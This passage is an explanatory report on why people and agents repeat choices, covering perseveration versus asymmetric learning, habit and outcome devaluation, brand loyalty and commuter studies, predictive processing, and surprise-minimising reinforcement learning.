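Psychologists often study repeated choice with a task very like the two cafés. A participant repeatedly chooses between two symbols on a screen, each of which pays out with a probability the participant has to discover. People tend to repeat their earlier choices more often than the payouts justify. The experimenters still disagree about why, even though they know every payout and so have far more information than an observer who only counts left turns.

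### Two ways to get stuck on a café

Most laboratory models start from a simple learning rule. The diner keeps an estimate $Q$ of how good each café is, between 0 and 1. After each lunch she moves the estimate for the café she chose part of the way towards what she got:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a good meal and 0 for a bad one, and the *learning rate* $\alpha$ sets how far she moves $Q$ toward $r$. The difference $r - Q$ is the *prediction error*.

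One explanation of excess repetition is that good results affect learning more than bad ones. An *asymmetric learner* has a learning rate $\alpha_+$ for results that are better than expected and a smaller rate $\alpha_-$ for results that are worse. Psychologists call this a *positivity bias*. In some experiments, people also see what they would have received from the other option. The bias then becomes a *confirmation bias*, in which people learn more from whatever supports their choice, including bad results for the option they rejected.

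Suppose the two rates are 0.5 and 0.2, and the diner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each café. She then has one good and one bad lunch at A. Her estimate for A ends at 0.6 if the bad meal came last and 0.7 if the good one did. Either way, she now rates A above B, even though half her meals there were bad, as she had expected. If both rates were 0.5, her estimate would end at 0.375 or 0.625, which average out to the 0.5 she started with.

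The other explanation is perseveration. In this model the two learning rates are equal, but the diner also carries a *choice trace* $C$ for each café, a record of how often and how recently she has gone there. After each lunch, the trace of the chosen café moves a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards 1 and the other trace moves the same fraction towards 0, whatever the meal was like. She then chooses A with probability

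$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\,(Q_A - Q_B) - \varphi\,(C_A - C_B)\right)}.$$

The number $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$ in the earlier notation, and $\varphi$ is the strength of perseveration. A negative $\varphi$ makes her alternate.

With $\beta = 5$, the asymmetric learner returns to A after those two lunches about two times in three, averaged over the two orders of the meals. So does a perseverating diner with both learning rates at 0.5, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\varphi = 1$. The perseverating diner reacts more strongly to the latest meal, returning with probability 53% if it was bad and 80% if it was good, compared with 62% and 73% for the asymmetric learner. An experimenter needs many choices to detect this difference, and a change in the perseverating diner's learning rate would shrink it.

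The asymmetric learner believes that A has better food. The perseverating diner has no such belief, and neither model was built to include any pleasure in the familiar. But the formula for $P(A)$ stays the same if we remove the perseveration term and add $(\varphi/\beta)\,C$ to the value of each café, which in this example is a reward of up to 0.2 of a good meal for doing the usual thing. A positive $\varphi$ therefore fits a habit and an action-familiarity reward equally well, at least if the diner thinks only about today. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, note that researchers have explained the term both as habit formation and as a change in preference caused by choosing. Experiments that use these models can separate repetition that depends on results from repetition that doesn't, but they can't tell whether the latter comes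 from habit or from liking the familiar.

### Does good news really count for more?

For years, researchers who fitted the asymmetric model to people's choices found a positivity bias. In 2018 Kentaro Katahira pointed out that this could be an artefact. If a participant tends to repeat choices regardless of their outcomes, and the model has no term for this perseveration, it can account for the extra repetition only by giving good news a higher learning rate. Inferring that a procrastinator doesn't care about finishing is the same kind of mistake.

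Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this in simulations and found that the reverse mistake also occurs. When they fitted a model with only perseveration to data from simulated asymmetric learners, the results showed perseveration that wasn't there. They proposed a hybrid model with both asymmetric updating and perseveration, which recovered the right explanation in their simulations whichever kind of agent had produced the data.

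They then ran an online experiment with 143 people. Each session had four pairs of symbols, and each pair appeared 24 times. In one pair, both symbols won 10 points half the time. In two pairs, one symbol won 25% of the time and the other 75%. In the last pair, the chances were 17% and 83%, and they swapped halfway through. When they fitted the asymmetric model, the usual bias appeared. Under the hybrid model, the bias disappeared, both when people saw only their own result and when they saw both results, while the perseveration remained.

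The result depends heavily on how many past choices the trace covers. An earlier study by Palminteri and colleagues still favoured asymmetric learning after allowing for perseveration, but its perseveration term included only the previous choice. Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed those data with a trace that fades gradually. The asymmetry disappeared where people had seen only the result of the option they chose, and became much smaller where they had also seen the result of the other option. In data from another task, by Niv and colleagues, people learned more from bad news than from good. That difference remained with the gradual trace, and there was almost no perseveration. So whether perseveration explains the asymmetry seems to depend on the task. Niv's participants sometimes had no free choice, which may have kept them from building up a run of repeated choices.

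Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, replied with a larger reanalysis of nine experiments, with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding gradual perseveration to the model made the confirmation bias significantly smaller, but the bias stayed above zero in most of the experiments and when all nine were combined.

That might have settled the matter if the hybrid model were as reliable as its first simulations suggested. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, tested it on ten experiments in four steps:

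1. Fit each participant's choices with a model that perseverates but learns equally from good and bad news.
2. Use the fitted numbers to simulate 1,001 artificial participants for each real one.
3. Fit the hybrid model to the artificial choices.
4. Check whether it reports a confirmation bias, which none of the artificial participants has.

The false bias appeared in nearly every experiment, partly because researchers commonly start by assuming that $\varphi$, the strength of perseveration, is probably close to zero. This lowers the estimate of perseveration, and the fitted model then accounts for the remaining repetition with a false bias. Dropping the assumption reduced the false bias but did not eliminate it, because the estimates are also skewed when there are few choices. In one typical design, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 choices per person, but most of these experiments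 collect 200 to 400.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compared the bias in the real data with the false bias in the simulations. Only five of the ten experiments showed significantly more bias than perseveration alone would produce, or four when they measured the bias relative to the overall speed of learning. The pooled result was still clearly significant. People probably show both the bias and perseveration, but it would be rash to say how much of each any one person shows.

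They also suggested a task that doesn't require fitting a model. People first learn about four options, two with a high average payout and two with a low one. In each pair, payouts vary much more for one option than for the other. During learning, people choose between a high option and a low one, and see both results. Then they choose between the two high options and between the two low ones, without seeing the results. Someone who only perseverates should have no preference, because they chose the two high options about equally often during learning. Someone with a confirmation bias should prefer the more variable high option, whose best results made a strong impression, and the less variable low option. Someone who likes risk would choose the more variable option both times. So far, this design has worked in simulations of learners.

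### When does repeating yourself pay?

These tendencies are surprisingly common if they are errors, so Hoxha and colleagues simulated evolution in artificial agents to see whether the tendencies offer an advantage. Each agent had its own learning rates, perseveration strength and other settings, and made 160 choices between two options. The researchers ranked the 1,000 agents in each generation by how often they chose the better option. The bottom 50 died out and the top 50 left two descendants each. After 200 generations, the researchers measured the population's average tendencies. They ran the simulation 100 times for each environment.

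| Environment (chances of reward) | Runs ending with positivity bias | Runs ending with perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: 95% and 5% | 100% | 84% |
| Hard: 55% and 45% | 100% | 0% |
| Generous: 95% and 45% | 36% | 80% |
| Two long periods of 80 choices each | 100% | 100% |
| One reversal at a fixed time | 100% | 0% |
| 31 reversals at fixed times | 0% | 0% |

Perseveration helps once an agent has found the better option, because it keeps the agent from leaving after a run of bad luck. Before then, it can keep the agent on the worse option. It also hurts when the options swap values, and every environment with such reversals produced agents that tended to alternate instead.

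The positivity bias did well almost everywhere except where rewards were plentiful or reversals frequent. Some arithmetic makes the first exception less surprising. If the diner keeps going to a café where a meal is good with probability $p$, her estimate settles on average at

$$Q = \frac{\alpha_+\,p}{\alpha_+\,p + \alpha_-\,(1-p)}.$$

With rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the estimates for two poor cafés with chances of 0.3 and 0.1 settle at 0.52 and 0.22. The bias widens the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.30, which makes the better café easier to pick. For two good cafés with chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the estimates settle at 0.96 and 0.85, and the gap narrows from 0.20 to about 0.10.

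Only choosing the better option counted, so none of these agents gained anything from familiarity. A creature could therefore come to repeat itself more than its experience justifies without ever enjoying repetition. But the simulations are weak evidence of how perseveration actually arose, because the results depended on the starting settings. In the 75% and 25% environment, populations that started with every setting at zero always evolved perseveration. Those that started with equal learning rates of 0.5 and no perseveration evolved it in only 64% of runs, and those that started with a positivity bias never did.

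### A habit that passes for learning

Both models assume that people keep a running average of their results. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that in at least one kind of task they don't. Collins analysed seven data sets from 594 people who had to learn which of three keys went with each picture, with two to six pictures at a time. In six of the seven data sets, the feedback was always truthful.

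Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people learned from their failures. Someone who has pressed one wrong key should avoid it and try the other. People did this when they had only a few pictures to remember. But in four of the five data sets that included sets of six pictures, errors on those sets no longer depended on which wrong key had already failed. In two data sets, late errors even tended to repeat earlier ones.

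A combination of two processes explained this best. *Working memory* stores which key was right or wrong, but it holds only a few items and loses them quickly. A slower process strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, in the same way whether the press was right or wrong. The slower process would perform no better than chance by itself, but it does well in combination because working memory leads the person to press the right key often enough for that to become the habit.

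The diner could choose the same way. Suppose that on half of days she thinks about recent meals and goes to A 80% of the time, and on the other half she goes to each café as often as she has in the past. The share of her habitual visits that go to A will also settle at 80%, because that is the only share $f$ that satisfies $f = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 f$. An observer could easily conclude that all her choices reflect what she thinks of the food. If the cafés then swap cooks and she goes to A on only 20% of the days when she thinks about it, she will at first still go there on 50% of days overall. The observer might take this for an attachment to café A.

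Collins's data rule out the usual forms of the standard account, in which a slow average of rewards drives these choices. As Collins acknowledges, there could still be a third process that learns from rewards but contributes little here. Only one of the seven data sets, with 34 people, had feedback as unreliable as the meals at the cafés.

Other recent work also casts doubt on running averages. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found that successful models of a large set of human choices need several flexible memories. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examines programs that an AI wrote to predict people's choices among four options. In a simplified version of these programs, the latest reward replaces the old value of the chosen option. If people choose this way, some of the debate over learning rates has been about a quantity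 they may not have.

### Spoiling the reward

All the evidence described so far comes from fitting models to choices. *Outcome devaluation* is a more direct test, in which the experimenter makes the reward unattractive and checks whether the behaviour continues. Suppose the diner eats some of café A's food at a colleague's party, falls ill and can no longer stand it. If she still turns left the next day, wanting the food can't be the reason.

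Adams and Dickinson developed the standard version with rats. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter feeds the rat pellets until it is full, or pairs them with a drug that causes nausea.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

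In the last step, researchers withhold the pellets so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings food it dislikes. The rat has to rely on what it already knows about the lever and how it now feels about the food. After moderate training, rats press less for a food they have been put off than for one they still want, but after very long training, they keep pressing for the food they no longer want. Researchers call the first behaviour goal-directed and define the second as a habit.

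The definition goes slightly beyond the evidence. Continued pressing rules out a desire for the pellets, but a rat that had come to enjoy pressing the lever would also keep pressing. The rat is also tested in the same box, with all the cues that might trigger a habit. To separate habit from preference, researchers would need something like the diner's month across town, in which the animal has to make an effort to reach its usual lever when nothing around it prompts the response.

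Habits have been harder to study in people than in rats. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people, some for one day and others for three, to press keys for two snacks. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. The one-day group cut back on pressing for that snack, but the three-day group did not. For years this was the only experiment in which long training had produced a habit in people.

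De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to reproduce the effect of longer practice on habits. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials for each signal on the screen and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. A student with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal that had prevented shocks to that wrist. Longer practice made no difference to this. It also made no difference in a version with loud noises, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

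Failure on a devaluation test is also hard to interpret, because a person may have either an unusually strong habit or an ordinary habit and a weak ability to act on their goals. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do poorly on these tests, and de Wit and colleagues think their results favour the second explanation.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews two more attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues with brain scanning. Neither found that longer training mattered, but in both, most people kept pressing for the snack they were supposed to be tired of, even after one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task produced habits so readily that one day was enough.

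Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it during the test, so they might have been saving it for later. Some may not have eaten enough to be sick of it, and others may have pressed out of boredom. The team used money instead. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then announced that one of the two outcomes would now cost money instead of earning it. Most students stopped responding for that outcome, and the length of training again made no difference. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Persistence also depended on how well the devaluation had worked in the data from the two earlier experiments.

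In these experiments, researchers seem to have mistaken a preference for a habit, which is the reverse of the error that those who study repetition usually worry about. Devaluation can rule out a desire for the outcome only if the outcome has lost its value for that particular person, and an average rating for the group can't establish that.

Hardwick and colleagues did find habits in people, by forcing participants to respond very quickly. The same people followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. Time pressure might also help an observer tell whether the diner is acting from habit. If she turns left only when she is rushing, habit is a good explanation, because someone who enjoys her usual walk should still choose it after a minute's thought. The observer would have to check that she knew about any change to the cafés and had not forgotten it in her hurry.

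### True and spurious state dependence

Economists face the same problem with shoppers and commuters, who repeat their choices for decades rather than for the hour or few days of a laboratory study. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), James Heckman considered why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Being out of work might itself harm their chances, for example by eroding their skills. Heckman called this *true state dependence*, because the past event changes the person's later preferences or opportunities. Alternatively, the same people might have been at greater risk all along, and their past unemployment is only a sign of that risk. A researcher who doesn't allow for such differences between people will find *spurious state dependence*, wrongly concluding that past unemployment made later unemployment more likely.

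Suppose half of all diners eat at restaurant A on 90% of days and at restaurant B on the rest, the other half eat at A on only 10% of days, and where people ate yesterday has no effect on where they eat today. Of those who ate at A yesterday, 82% will eat there today, compared with 18% of those who ate at B. An observer who pooled all the diners would conclude that eating at A makes people want to return. The same two percentages would appear if everyone had the same tastes but repeated yesterday's choice 82% of the time.

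Researchers can separate habit from preference by looking at the order of choices. Diners who go to restaurant A twice in three days might, for example, choose A, A, B or A, B, A. If each diner has fixed tastes and past choices have no effect, the two sequences are equally common, each chosen by 4.5% of all diners. If diners tend to repeat yesterday's choice, 7.4% choose A, A, B and only 1.6% choose A, B, A.

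Even true state dependence has several possible explanations that researchers need to distinguish. Having lunch at a restaurant yesterday might strengthen a diner's habit of going there, make her like the place more, teach her something about the food, or spare her from reading a new menu.

### Shoppers who stay with a brand

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, tried to work through these explanations one at a time. They used records of households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice, in which households were more likely to buy the brand they had bought last time.

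Fixed differences in taste were the obvious explanation for the inertia. Dubé and colleagues allowed tastes to vary very flexibly between households, then checked their work by randomly shuffling the order of each household's purchases. Shuffling leaves the effect of fixed tastes intact, as it does in the diners' sequences, so any inertia caused by those tastes would have remained. The inertia largely disappeared, which means that the real order of purchases mattered.

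Households might also buy the same brand repeatedly because of a passing taste that lasts several shopping trips, such as a month of craving one brand of juice. To test this, the researchers looked at purchases made during price cuts, since a household that buys a brand because it is discounted probably doesn't crave it. Households tended to stay with the brand after these purchases too.

They tested two further explanations in a similar way, and the data supported neither. If shoppers stick with a brand to avoid searching the shelves, a prominent display of a rival brand should weaken their inertia. If they stick with it because they are still learning what each brand is like, the inertia should fade as they gain experience.

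Dubé and colleagues call the remaining explanation loyalty, meaning that buying a brand raises its later value to the household. Their model adds an amount to the value of the brand bought last. This is the perseveration term again, with $\tau = 1$, so the purchases fit a household that buys its usual brand without thinking just as well as one that has grown fond of it. The study is strong evidence against fixed tastes, passing tastes, searching and learning as the main causes of inertia in these two products, but it does not distinguish habit from a liking for the familiar.

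### Migrants and their old brands

In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) combined purchase records from about 38,000 American households, covering 238 kinds of packaged goods, with a survey of where people had lived before. The leading brand of a product often differs from one state to another. A newcomer to a state faces the same shelves, prices and advertisements as lifelong residents, so if the newcomer still buys differently, the difference must come from something in the past.

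Migrants closed about 60% of the gap between their old state's buying patterns and their new state's as soon as they moved. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close, and some was still detectable 50 years after the move.

The immediate 60% probably arose because people had been buying what was cheap, available and advertised around them. An observer who saw them only in their old state might have mistaken all of their loyalty for personal taste. Present conditions can't explain the other 40%. Ignorance of the local brands is also an unconvincing explanation for someone who has shopped beside them for decades, although a person who never tries a brand can stay ignorant of it indefinitely.

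The rest is the lasting effect of past experience, but the study does not determine what kind of effect it is. Migrants may have acquired a real taste for the flavour they grew up with, they may enjoy a brand because it is familiar, or they may have kept a shopping habit after moving. A habit tied to the look of a package could survive the move, though one tied to a particular shop would not. Some people may also have moved to places whose products they already liked, which would make the immediate change look larger than it was.

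### A strike on the London Underground

In all of these studies, people who repeat a choice may at least have found something that suits them. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) reports a case where many people kept repeating a choice that did not suit them.

In February 2014 a two-day strike closed many of London's Underground stations, forcing some commuters to find a new route while others could travel as usual. Electronic travel cards recorded where each passenger entered and left the network, so Larcom and colleagues could compare the two groups before, during and after the strike. These commuters made the same journey every working morning, so they had good reason to have found the best route already.

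When the strike ended, about one in twenty affected commuters kept using a new route. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map, a simplified diagram, most distorts real distances. This suggests the map had misled some passengers about which route was quicker. The researchers estimated that the time saved by those who switched for good eventually outweighed all the time commuters lost during the strike.

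For the people who switched, the study rules out the explanation that an inverse reinforcement learning method would normally give. Suppose a commuter's old route took three minutes longer than the new one. An observer who assumed that she knew both routes and chose the better one would have to infer that something about the old route, such as its familiarity, was worth at least three minutes a day to her. But if she had valued it that much, she would have gone back to it when it reopened. Larcom and colleagues also doubt that the effort of searching explains her earlier loyalty, because trying another route for one morning takes little time compared with what years of shorter journeys would save. They conclude that people experiment too little in normal times. The commuter resembles the newcomer who never returned to café A after one bad meal, except that a strike made her try the alternative.

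Habit could also have helped keep her on the old route, since two days of disruption would break a routine and give her a reason to reconsider it. The strike can't separate the effect of habit from that of a lack of information. It also reveals much less about the other nineteen commuters in twenty. Some were presumably already on the best route. Others may have returned to a slower one because they liked it, or because on the first normal morning they walked to the usual station without thinking.

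## Do any agents value predictability itself?

So far, this report has mostly treated a taste for the familiar as something an observer might wrongly infer. But some neuroscientists and philosophers think that brains, and perhaps all living things, do act to keep their surroundings predictable. If so, an observer who concludes that the diner likes routine may be right, even though her lunches don't show it.

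### Brains that predict

Worley's proposal about human values drew on *predictive processing*, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. Clark (2017), in *A nice surprise?*, describes two ways to do this. If you expect to see your cat and see a computer screen instead, your brain can change its prediction, which is perception, or turn your head until the cat comes into view, which is action. The brain also weights each error by how reliable the signal seems, so a large error in a noisy signal may have no effect.

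Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* is broader. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, explain that predictive processing is about how a brain deals with uncertain signals, while the free-energy principle is about how any living thing stays in the stable states that it needs to survive. According to the principle, it does so by keeping its sensory states unsurprising. The surprise of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability under the organism's model of the world:

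$$\text{surprise}(s) = -\log p(s).$$

Surprise in the formal sense differs from the feeling of surprise. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, repeats Clark's example of an elephant that appears on stage during a magic show. The audience may be astonished, but the elephant's appearance has low surprise in the formal sense because strange things are likely at magic shows.

If the diner knows the odds at café A, a good meal there has a surprise of 0.36 and a bad one 1.20. Her average surprise is 0.61 at A and 0.69 at B.

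An organism can rarely calculate surprise exactly, because many different causes could have produced what it senses. *Free energy* is a quantity that it can calculate:

$$F = -\log p(s) + D.$$

Here $D$ measures how far the organism's guess about the causes is from the best possible guess. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Perception lowers $D$ by improving the guess, and action lowers surprise by changing what the organism senses.

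### The dark room

A diner who cared only about minimising average surprise would skip both A and B and look for a café where every meal is bad, because her average surprise there would be zero. Critics make the same objection with the example of a dark, empty room. Nothing unexpected ever happens there, so a creature that minimised surprise should apparently go in and stay until it starved.

The usual reply is that evolution has fixed some of the creature's expectations. Suppose the diner's brain assigns a probability of 0.99 to being fed each afternoon and 0.01 to being hungry, regardless of her experience. Hunger in the dark room then has a surprise of 4.6, compared with 0.01 for having eaten, so she goes out for lunch.

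Clark worries that this stretches the word "expect", since someone halfway through a famine hardly expects food. Like Worley's set points, such fixed expectations can also explain too much. Clark cites a 1981 theorem by the statistician Lawrence Brown, which implies that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior expectations. A simple case shows why. Take any reward $u(s)$ and let

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{u(s)}}{Z}, \quad \text{so that} \quad -\log p(s) = \log Z - u(s),$$

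where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The least surprising state is now the most rewarding one, whatever the reward is. "Unsurprising" then just means "wanted", and has nothing to do with what the agent is used to.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, the psychologists Sun and Firestone imagine a more comfortable dark room, with a drip that supplies the right balance of nutrients, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. This "Homeostatic Room" satisfies every expectation about bodily states, but few people would want to stay there.

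Defenders of predictive processing can add more expectations to the theory. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggested that people make optimistic predictions, which might include seeing friends and going on hikes, and then act to make them come true. Sun and Firestone object that what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. The theory was supposed to replace beliefs and desires with predictions, but this reply reintroduces all the desires as optimistic predictions.

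Pessimistic predictions cause a further problem. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to watch them. If people act to make their predictions come true, this person should drink more instead. Defenders could answer that people don't know their own predictions, or that the real prediction is "I'll drink too much, or I'll prevent it". Sun and Firestone find the first answer implausible and the second hard to pin down, and neither answer clearly explains why someone who expects a stock-market crash doesn't try to cause one. A defender can avoid the problem by treating only some fixed expectations as goals, as Worley did with set points, but must then give up the idea that wanting something is the same as predicting it.

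Another reply, from Anil Seth and colleagues, is that leaving the dark room increases surprise now but reduces it later, because exploring improves the creature's predictions. This could explain why the diner tries a new café. Sun and Firestone ask how much later, since a day, a lifetime and the history of a species would give different answers. They also point out that people reread poems they know by heart, which teaches them little, and that some terminally ill patients take exciting trips although they have little time left to use what they learn.

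Clark accepts that no goal of this kind is enough by itself. If an agent wanted its prediction errors to keep falling, an endless supply of moderately easy puzzles on a screen would keep it in the dark room for ever. Clark thinks people avoid such traps because their brains give extra weight to errors about bodily needs, and because art, science and other cultural practices keep giving them new things to predict. On this view, culture and history are the main explanation for what people pursue. So even if brains minimise prediction error, an observer can't conclude that the diner enjoys a predictable lunch.

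### Why settled systems look as if they avoid surprise

Some defenders say the free-energy principle is a framework, not a hypothesis that observations could refute. Sun and Firestone reply that we can still ask which behaviour it helps to explain. The principle fits settled behaviour far too easily to help explain it.

A system is in a steady state when the share of time it spends in each state no longer changes. If we use those shares as the probabilities, the states it occupies most often have the lowest surprise by definition. Whenever something pushes the system into a rare state, it sooner or later returns to a common one. A marble in a gently shaken bowl spends most of its time near the bottom and rolls back after every jolt, as if it were correcting a surprise, but nobody thinks it has preferences.

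*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) uses an inequality that makes this more precise. Whatever probabilities an observer assigns to a system's states, the average surprise is at least the entropy of the system's actual behaviour, and the two are equal only if the probabilities match that behaviour. So an observer who fits the probabilities to what the system does will always find that the system's average surprise is as low as its behaviour allows.

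For a diner who goes to A on 90% of days, the surprise is 0.105 at A and 2.303 at B. These are the action-familiarity rewards with the signs reversed, and they are the same whether she goes for the food, the trees or no reason. To show that she values predictability, an observer would need to see her give up something else for it, for example by choosing the café where the meals are reliably bad.

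### An agent built to avoid surprise

With an artificial agent, researchers can write the reward themselves and don't have to infer it. Berseth and colleagues built agents that are rewarded only for being in predictable states. Their method, surprise minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL), repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and reaches a new state $s$.
2. It receives a reward of $\log p(s)$, where $p$ is a model fitted to the states it has visited so far in this attempt at the task.
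3. The program adds the new state to the record and refits the model.
4. The agent chooses its next action, taking into account the state, the model and the time.

The reward depends only on how familiar the state is. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy between attempts. The agent needs access to the model because each action also changes what will be familiar later.

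Suppose the diner gets this reward, and her model records only which café she was in. The model starts with one imaginary visit to each café so that no probability is zero. The table shows what happens if she chooses A by chance on her first day and keeps going back.

| Lunches so far, all at A | Reward for A today | Reward for B today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 | −0.41 | −1.10 |
| 10 | −0.09 | −2.48 |
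| 100 | −0.01 | −4.62 |

Every lunch at A makes A more rewarding and B less so. If she had started at B, the reverse would have happened. So for such an agent, staying in any state makes staying there more rewarding.

A much weaker preference for familiarity can have the same effect when she also cares about food. Suppose her reward is the quality of the meal plus 0.05 times $\log p(s)$, and she thinks only about today. She arrives in the city while A is closed for repairs and eats at B for 11 weeks, or 55 office lunches. When A reopens, its food is better by 0.2, but familiarity gives B an advantage of 0.05 × log 56, just over 0.2. She therefore stays at B, and its familiarity advantage grows every day.

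The agent can't stay in just any state, though. In Tetris, blocks keep falling whatever the player does, so the player can keep the board looking the same only by clearing rows. Berseth and colleagues found that their agent learned to play almost perfectly, about as well as one trained on the game's real reward. In a shooting game, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

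In these cases, an observer could easily make the opposite mistake to the one Demski warned about. Someone watching the Tetris agent would probably conclude that it wanted to clear rows or survive, when it was only rewarded for familiar boards. Berseth and colleagues redirected the agent by starting its record with a picture of a checkerboard pattern, which it then tried to build. The expectation they supplied had become a goal, much as defenders of predictive processing suggest happens with hunger.

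The agent can also accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the best policy was to search for a safe room, even though the doors were in different places each time and finding them was surprising. But the agent didn't explore enough to discover this policy until the researchers added a bonus for visiting new states.

Predictability depends on what the agent senses. If the diner's model recorded the quality of her meals instead of which café she visited, a run of lunches at B would not make B itself more attractive, and she would prefer A for its lower average surprise. Berseth and colleagues note that designers could steer an agent by choosing what it observes.

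Other researchers have added the method to an ordinary reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied it to a program that manages energy use. A familiarity reward with a weight of about 0.12 worked best, and energy use in the simulations became steadier. An observer who inferred that this program prefers predictability would be right, because familiarity is part of its reward.

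### Agents that seek surprise

Researchers more often give an agent a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward for reaching states the agent can't yet predict well. Berseth and colleagues tested two such methods on the same tasks. The curious agents filled the Tetris board with increasingly varied patterns, and the curious humanoids jumped off the cliff.

These tasks favoured the agent that avoids surprise, since they were chosen for being unstable. Berseth and colleagues also compared the variety of each agent's states with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, a curious agent scored only 1.5 higher than the random agent, while SMiRL scored 11.9 lower, because random play already produced novelty and keeping order took skill. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the curious agent scored 17.2 higher and SMiRL only 2.9 lower, so finding novelty was the harder task.

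This complicates the argument that, because programmers have found a taste for surprise useful, evolution probably favoured one too. Evolution may have done so where animals encountered food and danger only by exploring, but not where storms and predators already surprised them often.

Animals could also have evolved both a taste for predictability and curiosity. In the earlier example, the diner's dislike of unfamiliarity and her curiosity cancelled out because both depended on the same count of visits. In agents that combine SMiRL with curiosity, the SMiRL reward measures surprise against the present attempt, while the curiosity reward measures it against all past experience, so the two can work together. Adding curiosity helped the humanoid learn to walk on a treadmill.

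Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents seek a different kind of surprise, which is doing better than they expected. The prediction error at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t),$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the agent's estimate of the value function. Adding up the discounted errors cancels all the estimates except the first, leaving

$$U(s) = V(s) - \hat{V}(s).$$

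The agent maximises $U$, the amount by which the true value exceeds the agent's estimate. Going to A every day is worth 7 to the diner. If she has estimated it at 5, she can expect a total error of 2, but once her estimate reaches 7, she can expect none. Gershman says that a goal she has fully mastered is "played out", and she will choose another that promises a good surprise.

This requires her estimate to change slowly. If she knew that A was worth 7 and updated her estimate at once, she would have no surprise to look forward to. Gershman also considers an agent that values both reward and good surprises. Once it has learned everything, the surprises disappear and only the ordinary value, scaled down, remains. With a reward weight of 0.25, the values of 7 for A and 5 for B become 1.75 and 1.25, so she still goes to A every day. An agent that loves good surprises can therefore settle into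 the same routine as one that doesn't.

Some of Gershman's evidence comes from a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between an option that always delivered food and one that did so half the time. They preferred the unreliable option if a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming, even though choosing it halved their food. When the lights did not signal the outcome, they strongly preferred the reliable option. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the unreliable option, so the light that signalled food was a good surprise. This is possible, but the experiment did not measure what the pigeons expected.

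Gershman also says that overestimating a value produces a positive expected error, and uses this to explain why people avoid bad news. But the formula gives a negative error. Gershman's other explanation, that people put off errors they expect to be negative, does fit the formula.

Children's games are easier to reconcile with the theory. In another experiment, most children told to fetch a pencil from a wall took one they could reach, but children told to play a game to get it tended to jump for a higher one. Gershman interprets this as children at play choosing their own goals, which may differ from those an adult would set, but pursuing them efficiently. Gershman also cites studies in which people preferred tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard and so let them improve. The theory is not yet a practical algorithm, and Gershman leaves open whether it describes how people choose goals.

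### Do people like what they have seen before?

The most direct evidence that people like familiar things comes from experiments that control what becomes familiar. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that mere repeated exposure is "a sufficient condition" for a more favourable attitude (quoted in Kirby, 2014, *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*). Psychologists call this the *mere-exposure effect*.

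Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, describe a typical experiment. People watch a slideshow in which some images appear nine times, some three times and some once, and then rate how much they like each one. The experimenter decides how often each image appears, so people can't have seen an image more often because they already liked it. The images also give them no reward to learn about. The experiment therefore avoids the two main difficulties in interpreting the diner's routine.

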